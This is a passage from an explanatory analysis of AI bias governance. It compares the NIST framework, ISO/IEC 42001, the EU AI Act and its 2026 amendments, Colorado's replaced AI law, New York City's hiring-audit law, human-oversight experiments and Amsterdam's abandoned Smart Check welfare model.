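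For Measure, the hospital tests the tool on 10,000 past visits, 200 of them by patients who turned out to be critically ill. The tool rates 174 of the 200 (87%) as urgent. It catches 138 of the 150 who spoke English well (92%) but only 36 of the 50 who needed an interpreter (72%), a gap that the overall rate could hide. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few patients in the smaller group.

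Under Manage, the hospital decides what to do about the gap. It could reject the tool, ask the vendor to retrain it, or have a nurse assess everyone who needs an interpreter, whatever the tool's rating. It then repeats the test every few months and plans in advance how to withdraw the tool if the results get worse.

The NIST framework's main weakness is that it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A hospital could measure the 20-point gap, record it, accept it and still say it had followed the framework. The record would at least make it hard for the hospital to claim later that nobody there knew about the gap.

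In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. At state level, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that follow NIST's companion guide for generative AI, and Colorado's first AI law used the main framework as a benchmark.

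### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Its main addition is certification, in which an outside body checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, reports the results to senior managers and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. A companion standard published in 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers.

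If the triage tool's vendor applied for a certificate, the certifier would ask for the record of the 20-point gap and evidence that someone had followed it up. It would not normally rerun the tool on 10,000 visits. The certificate therefore shows that the vendor has a process for finding and fixing bias, but the gap could still be 2 points in one certified vendor's tool and 20 in another's.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification also doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act regulates the risks that a particular product poses to people, while ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concerns how an organisation runs itself, so European standards bodies have had to write separate standards for the Act.

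### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit, public benefits, emergency triage, policing and the courts. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A company that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

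None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and changed some of their content.

The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would probably not cover some of the software behind the famous cases, such as Robodebt, which applied a formula that officials had chosen. Most developers will check their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

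### Assessing a system before use

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, which prevents it from choosing the most flattering fairness measure afterwards.

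The standard of reasonable foreseeability covers many unintended side effects, probably including the health-care algorithm's.

Under Article 27, some deployers must carry out their own assessment of a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. A public hospital would have to do this for the triage tool. This duty would have been useful in the Dutch childcare scandal, because the tax authority would have had to write down in 2013 what would happen to a family the model wrongly flagged.

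Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens CVs doesn't have to do an assessment, although hiring is on the high-risk list. The 2026 regulation lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires, which avoids duplication. But a privacy assessment may barely cover whether a system treats groups differently, so a deployer that only copies from it could miss bias.

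### Examining the data

Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measures, a requirement aimed at proxies. The company that built the health-care algorithm would have had to state that it was using medical spending as a proxy for medical need, and a reader might have objected.

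The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", and requiring a set percentage would not help much. In a test set of 1,000 faces, a group that makes up 4.4% has 44 members. If a product misclassifies 10% of that group, the error rate measured on 44 people could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. With 400 people, the range narrows to roughly 7% to 13%. The developer needs enough people from each group to measure that group's error rate, whatever its share of the population.

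To compare ethnic groups, a company also has to know who belongs to them. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, so a company that checks for racial bias to comply with another law could break this one. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The EU's stated reasons are that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that biased tools outside the high-risk list can keep people from public services.

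An organisation may use such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why the data was needed. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the "strict necessity" test was missing from the Commission's proposal and returned during the negotiations.

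Some of these safeguards may hinder good testing. If an outside auditor counts as another party, a company could not show the auditor the data needed for a racial bias audit. A company that deletes the data after fixing a bias has to collect it again to check whether the fix lasted. The permission also doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. Still, the change removes a plausible excuse for not checking, and it took effect in July 2026, well before the duties it supports. Sex and age were never on the forbidden list, so companies could always test for bias against women or older people.

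### Testing and monitoring

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and their developers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. An overall figure such as the triage tool's 87% can hide a large gap between groups, so Article 13 also requires performance figures for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that go on learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The triage tool could easily create such a feedback loop. Patients it rates as less urgent wait longer and have fewer tests, so doctors record fewer serious diagnoses for them. If the tool then learns from those records, it will rate similar patients even lower. One remedy is to have nurses assess a small random sample of patients without seeing the tool's rating,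 and to give those cases extra weight in training.

One of the rule's two gaps matters little. A vendor that retrains its model once a year and ships a new version could argue that its system does not keep learning after release. But Article 10 would still cover most of these cases, because it requires developers to look for bias especially where a system's outputs influence future inputs.

The larger gap is in predictive policing, the best-known example of a feedback loop. The policing entries in Annex III cover tools that assess individuals, for instance by estimating someone's risk of reoffending. Software that forecasts which streets will see crime does not assess individuals, so it is probably not high-risk, and the rule on feedback loops would not apply to it.

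The security requirements in Article 15 explicitly mention data poisoning. They would require a developer to protect a hiring model against the kind of bias that researchers have deliberately introduced in experiments.

After release, the deployer takes over part of the work. Under Article 26 it must follow the instructions, make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and monitor the system. If the system appears to pose a risk, the deployer must stop using it and tell the developer. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is long enough for a rejected applicant who complains promptly, but too short for cases like that of the Dutch families, who spent years trying to find out what had happened to them.

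### Keeping a human in charge

The Act splits human oversight between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

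This division makes sense because either side can undermine the other's work. The Dutch officials had the authority to clear a family, but the system gave them no reason for its score. A triage nurse might have a tool that explains its results perfectly but a manager who complains whenever somebody overrides it. However, the Act sets no minimum time per decision, so a deployer could give a well-trained reviewer 500 cases a day. Experiments give some evidence on whether human reviewers catch many errors even in good conditions.

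The 2026 regulation weakened a related duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required developers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, and the article states that they need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on small companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, is nearly right to say that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, but this duty is an exception.

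### Informing and explaining

Under Article 26, deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work. These duties address the most basic complaint in cases such as the one against Workday, that applicants can't challenge software they don't know about.

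Article 86 goes further by letting a person whom such a decision significantly harms ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant might learn that the tool scored the CV at 58, that the cut-off was 70, and that a gap in employment cost the most points. The applicant could then correct a mistake or suspect indirect discrimination, but could not prove discrimination without figures for other applicants. National equality bodies have a better chance of proving it, since Article 77 lets them obtain a developer's or deployer's documentation. Under the 2026 regulation, their requests go through the market authority, which must answer without undue delay.

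It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are among those postponed.

People in the EU already have a narrower right to an explanation under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The right covers only decisions that are fully automated or depend heavily on an automated score.

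### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for high-risk AI systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, instead of August 2027. The existing bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerable people, remain in force, as do the duties of companies that build general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

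The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Under the Act, a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, each developer would have to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative" data without knowing whether a regulator would agree. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

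This is a good reason to postpone Articles 10 and 15, which depend on technical detail, but not to postpone the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. An employer doesn't need a standard to disclose this on its careers page, but the duty is in the same part of the Act and was postponed with the rest.

More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital amendments that included the regulation, calling the package a historic rollback of digital rights. They generally complained that the EU was giving up protections it had only just won, under pressure from industry. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 also had some reason to regret it.

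A less obvious objection is that the delay permanently exempts more systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The regulation clarified that a developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A CV screener first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

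Developers update software often, so many exemptions won't last long. Until they end, however, the rule discourages developers from fixing biases they discover in old models. Removing a bias might require a substantial redesign, which would bring the product under the full set of duties and cost more than leaving the model alone.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. It covered decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal and essential government services.

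Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, can be vague, so the law listed concrete steps. An organisation that took them would have been presumed in court to have used reasonable care. For example, a company with 200 employees that screened applicants with AI would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. If it discovered that the tool had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the programme and the assessment.

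Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reported. He objected, in part, that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. This was slightly odd, since American employment law has done the same for hiring tests since 1971. His worry that compliance would burden small technology companies was more reasonable. Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

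### xAI's lawsuit and the replacement law

In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's law, arguing mainly that the state was violating free speech by forcing developers to change what their models produce. The US Justice Department soon joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law denied people equal protection because it forbade some racial distinctions and approved others. The clause most vulnerable to this argument said that using AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination did not count as algorithmic discrimination.

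No court has had to rule on these arguments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support for it in both parties. The replacement's literal text doesn't repeal the old duties until January 2027, so they seem to have been law since 30 June without anyone enforcing them.

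The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps most of the duties to inform people but drops most of the duties to look for bias.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Manage risk | A programme judged against the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | None |
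| Assess impact | At the start, every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Inform deployers | Uses, training data, known or foreseeable limitations, and how the developer tested for discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Give notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
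| Explain an adverse decision | The main reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role, with details of the system and data on request |
| Correct errors | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
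| Report discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Keep records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The change from "known or foreseeable" limitations to "known" ones may matter most. A developer that never tested its tool on women could still be at fault under the 2024 law, because the risk was foreseeable, but under the 2026 law it has no known limitation to disclose. This gives developers a reason not to test for limitations. The threat of a discrimination suit gives them a reason to test, but a claimant would first have to find the disparity without the developer's help.

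Applicants also lose the right to hear the main reasons for a rejection. They will learn that software contributed to the decision, and can ask for its name, version and developer, and the kinds of data it used. Knowing that the software used their employment history is less useful than knowing that a gap in that history led to the rejection.

The 2026 law is stronger in a few respects. It covers technology that uses computation on personal data to score, rank or classify people, whether or not the technology learns. It would therefore cover a fixed rule that rejects older applicants, like iTutorGroup's, which the 2024 law probably would not have covered and the EU's law probably would not cover. It also defines human review as review by someone who is trained, has the authority to overturn the decision, has access to the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the system.

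It also stops developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers. If a biased tool leads to illegal discrimination, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer by fault. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% responsible. The developer owes $70,000, and a contract clause making the employer pay that share is void. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to, which is fair to a developer whose customer misuses a good product.

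The new law would barely affect the hospital with the triage tool, because most of it does not apply to health-care providers covered by federal privacy law, except when they make decisions about jobs. A hospital in Colorado only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with more detail if software decides who gets financial help. Federal regulators oversee some medical software, but a patient the tool ranked too low would have no right under this law to an explanation or a human review.

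Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. A part-time official can't check many hiring tools, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints from applicants.

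The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day and has scheduled a public hearing on a draft for 26 October. Technology companies, banks and other businesses have asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft, saying that it may conflict with existing laws and leaves too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their objection to the timing is reasonable, since a company could get the final rules only days before it has to follow them.

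### Connecticut and the federal effort to override state laws

The first duties under Connecticut's CART Act began on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that employers who file official notice of a mass layoff must now disclose whether AI played a part. These disclosures give the state data on a side effect of AI otherwise known mostly from anecdotes, though employers can attribute a layoff to something else.

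The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national policy. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considers burdensome. It cited Colorado's 2024 law as an example, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out the same law again, although Colorado had already voted to replace it.

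The charge that the law forces false outputs doesn't fit the 2024 text very well. The law prohibited only differences that were already unlawful, and an employer can defend an accurate, job-related test even if groups score differently on it. A nervous developer might still distort a model's outputs to be safe, and the Office of Legal Counsel sees the same incentive in disparate impact law generally.

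An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. States have continued to regulate AI, as the October events in Colorado and Connecticut show, but federal pressure has had some effect. Colorado replaced its law within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention, although its legislators had been trying to revise it for two years.

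### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must assess the risks of AI systems before and during use, give people effective ways to challenge decisions that significantly affect their human rights, and make sure that the systems respect equality and the ban on discrimination.

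The treaty binds governments and takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. A welfare agency's fraud model would therefore be fully covered, while the rules for a private employer's CV screener would depend on the country.

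## Whether audits, human review and appeals work

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms, so it has the longest record to judge. That record is poor. The law leaves employers a lot of room to avoid it, and the city barely enforced it for the first two years.

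### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" on applicants or on staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

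The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

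Local Law 144 sets no minimum result that a tool must reach in its audit. In one of the rule's worked examples, White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might lose a discrimination suit. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, so employers would buy fairer tools. The audits also cover only race and sex, so they would not reveal the age bias that applicants allege in the Workday case.

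The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but weights all three factors equally does not. Applicants and researchers can't tell which of these an employer is doing.

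### How few employers posted audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had posted an audit.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit on their websites were breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report well. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them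 for jobs in New York.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish. A posted audit with a low impact ratio could be evidence in a discrimination suit, which can cost much more than a year of maximum fines for one violation ($547,500). In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, most likely because employers mostly publish good results.

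A later, larger search, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits and more low ratios. It collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, up to November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to, because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio puts a whole audit in the 53%.

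Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers for which they found no 2024 report may have stopped using the tool.

### How an audit can miss bias

Even an employer that follows the rules exactly can publish an audit that hides bias. The easiest way is to combine its data with data from another employer that uses the same tool.

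| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer Y | 360 of 900 (40%) | 378 of 900 (42%) | 1.05 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 398 of 1,000 (39.8%) | 0.995 |

Women who apply to X succeed at half the rate of men, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times. The gap nearly disappears when the figures for X and Y are combined, because Y has nine times as many applicants and slightly favours women.

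The rules allow X to post the pooled ratio. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data too, or if it has never used the tool before. X qualifies once it gives the auditor its 200 records, even though it has enough applicants for an audit of its own. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant data may still choose a pooled audit. The rules don't require the auditor to report X's figures separately.

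Allowing pooling makes some sense because an employer with 30 applicants a year can't distinguish bias from chance. But the city could have let small employers pool their data while requiring larger ones to publish their own figures alongside the pooled ones.

This problem occurs in practice. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, mostly for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers is a plausible cause. Pooling across jobs can cause the same problem, as it did at the hiring company pymetrics.

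The rule for scoring tools has a different flaw, because the audit measures the tool at the median score even if the employer uses another cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 are men and 30 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Missing data is an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. For example, a tool might select 90 of 200 women (45%) and half of the men, for a ratio of 0.90, while another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. If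 it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

In this worst case, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many reassuring results dependent on people the auditor didn't count.

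Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some of these tests were close to meaningless. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to rules that let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one who makes those decisions in the employer's favor.

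### What the Comptroller found

DCWP mostly waited for complaints about Local Law 144. It testified to the city council that it had not received many and preferred an "education-first approach". In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found a less favorable explanation for the low number of complaints than employer compliance.

The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the audit findings, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline. The hotline misdirected 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

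DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. DCWP had not followed its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office. Its review included only companies that researchers had already identified as having posted an audit, so it did not cover employers that had posted none.

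DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, ask the technology office for help, and have employers demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, since an agency that doesn't look for violations will find little evidence of them.

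Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. Still, their account matches DLA Piper's on every point that both cover.

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

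More inspectors should help with employers that post defective audits, but less with employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, because that decision depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score. Even if Local Law 144 were perfectly enforced, X could still post its pooled 0.995.

### British audits of the developers

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that build or supply recruitment tools, with their agreement, and published the results in November 2024. Its auditors examined how the tools handled personal data, whereas New York's auditors mostly calculate ratios from a table of outcomes.

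The audits found problems that an impact ratio would not show. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, which is intrusive and a poor basis for testing bias. Some collected far more information than necessary and kept it indefinitely. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

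This looks like a better way to find faults, and one developer's correction can reach all its customers. But the companies volunteered, and a developer with something to hide probably would not. The developers agreed to improve their tools, but the regulator published no selection rates from before and after the changes, so its report doesn't show whether fewer applicants were treated unfairly as a result.

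### Reviewers who follow the machine

Human review is the remedy that lawmakers turn to most often, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on officials to notice when an algorithm was wrong and overrule it. He argued that people mostly lack this ability. In experiments, people deferred to bad advice and overruled good advice.

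Green thinks this makes the rules worse than useless in some cases, because an agency can justify a dubious algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require the agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that its form of human oversight works, and would give the public a say before the agency goes ahead.

The best evidence on biased hiring recommendations supports the first part of his argument. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States played recruiters online. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants did the first round alone and the next three with recommendations that they believed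 came from an AI system but that the researchers had set.

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no recommendations or even-handed ones, but they copied the bias when the recommendations were biased. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
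|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted a little when the bias was total, but barely at all when it was moderate, the kind real models are more likely to have. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them in some conditions. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, told the University of Washington that unless the bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

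The experiment probably overstates how easily people follow an AI's advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants had to pick three people, so someone with no strong preference lost nothing by following it. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired has more reason to think the choice through. But hiring experience made no detectable difference, and a recruiter with hundreds of applications may have less than four minutes for five of them.

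Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. That seems right for bias that shows up only over hundreds of decisions, since a reviewer who sees five candidates has almost no chance of detecting it. The same reviewer might be good at spotting that a tool has misread a date or confused two people with the same name.

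Testing people's unconscious associations between race and status before they choose candidates may help. Participants who had taken such a test chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often, but no single comparison was statistically significant, so it would be unwise to base a policy on this result.

Making people think before they see the advice has somewhat better support. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, so if an employer adopts one, its recruiters will probably look for ways around it.

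Human review is still useful, but more of the effort should go into correcting the tool. Participants who got neutral recommendations made neutral choices, so correcting the tool helped more than anything the researchers tried on the people using it.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do everything right

Amsterdam took nearly all the obvious precautions with Smart Check, which makes it a more useful test than most failures of AI governance, where the organisation skipped them.

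Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. It gave each application a risk score based on municipal data such as income, assets, family composition and earlier claims. An employee then investigated the applications with high scores, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

Amsterdam knew what could go wrong with a welfare fraud algorithm. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a system in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam officials admitted to Lighthouse Reports, for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that the city had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

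For Smart Check, Amsterdam consulted experts, tested for bias, built in technical safeguards and asked benefit recipients what they thought. An MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center described the city as "more or less following every recommendation" for ethical AI. The system's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights.

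The tests found that the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that the pilot showed bias again, including against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The pilot also did not show that the model was better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation.

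The correction may have failed because the developers had fitted it to old cases. New applicants differ from the people whom officials investigated years earlier, so weights that balanced the errors for those people may not do so for new applicants. The pilot was also fairly small, so chance could explain some of the difference.

People who worked on or around the project disagree about what it proved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had thought from the start that Smart Check threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that "no amount of technical tweaking could fix", in the wording of the Rainforest Journalism Fund's version of the article. On this view, governance failed because the city spent years on careful work and still ended up with a biased model. The city would have done better to listen to the benefit recipients who had opposed the idea, and an organisation with less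 money and patience could hardly expect a better result.

The pilot can also be read as evidence that governance worked. The city ran it to measure bias on real applicants, found bias, and stopped before using the model on everyone. The pilot ended within months and did very little damage compared with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran for more than three years despite legal advice against it, or the Dutch tax authority's model, which had been in use since 2013.

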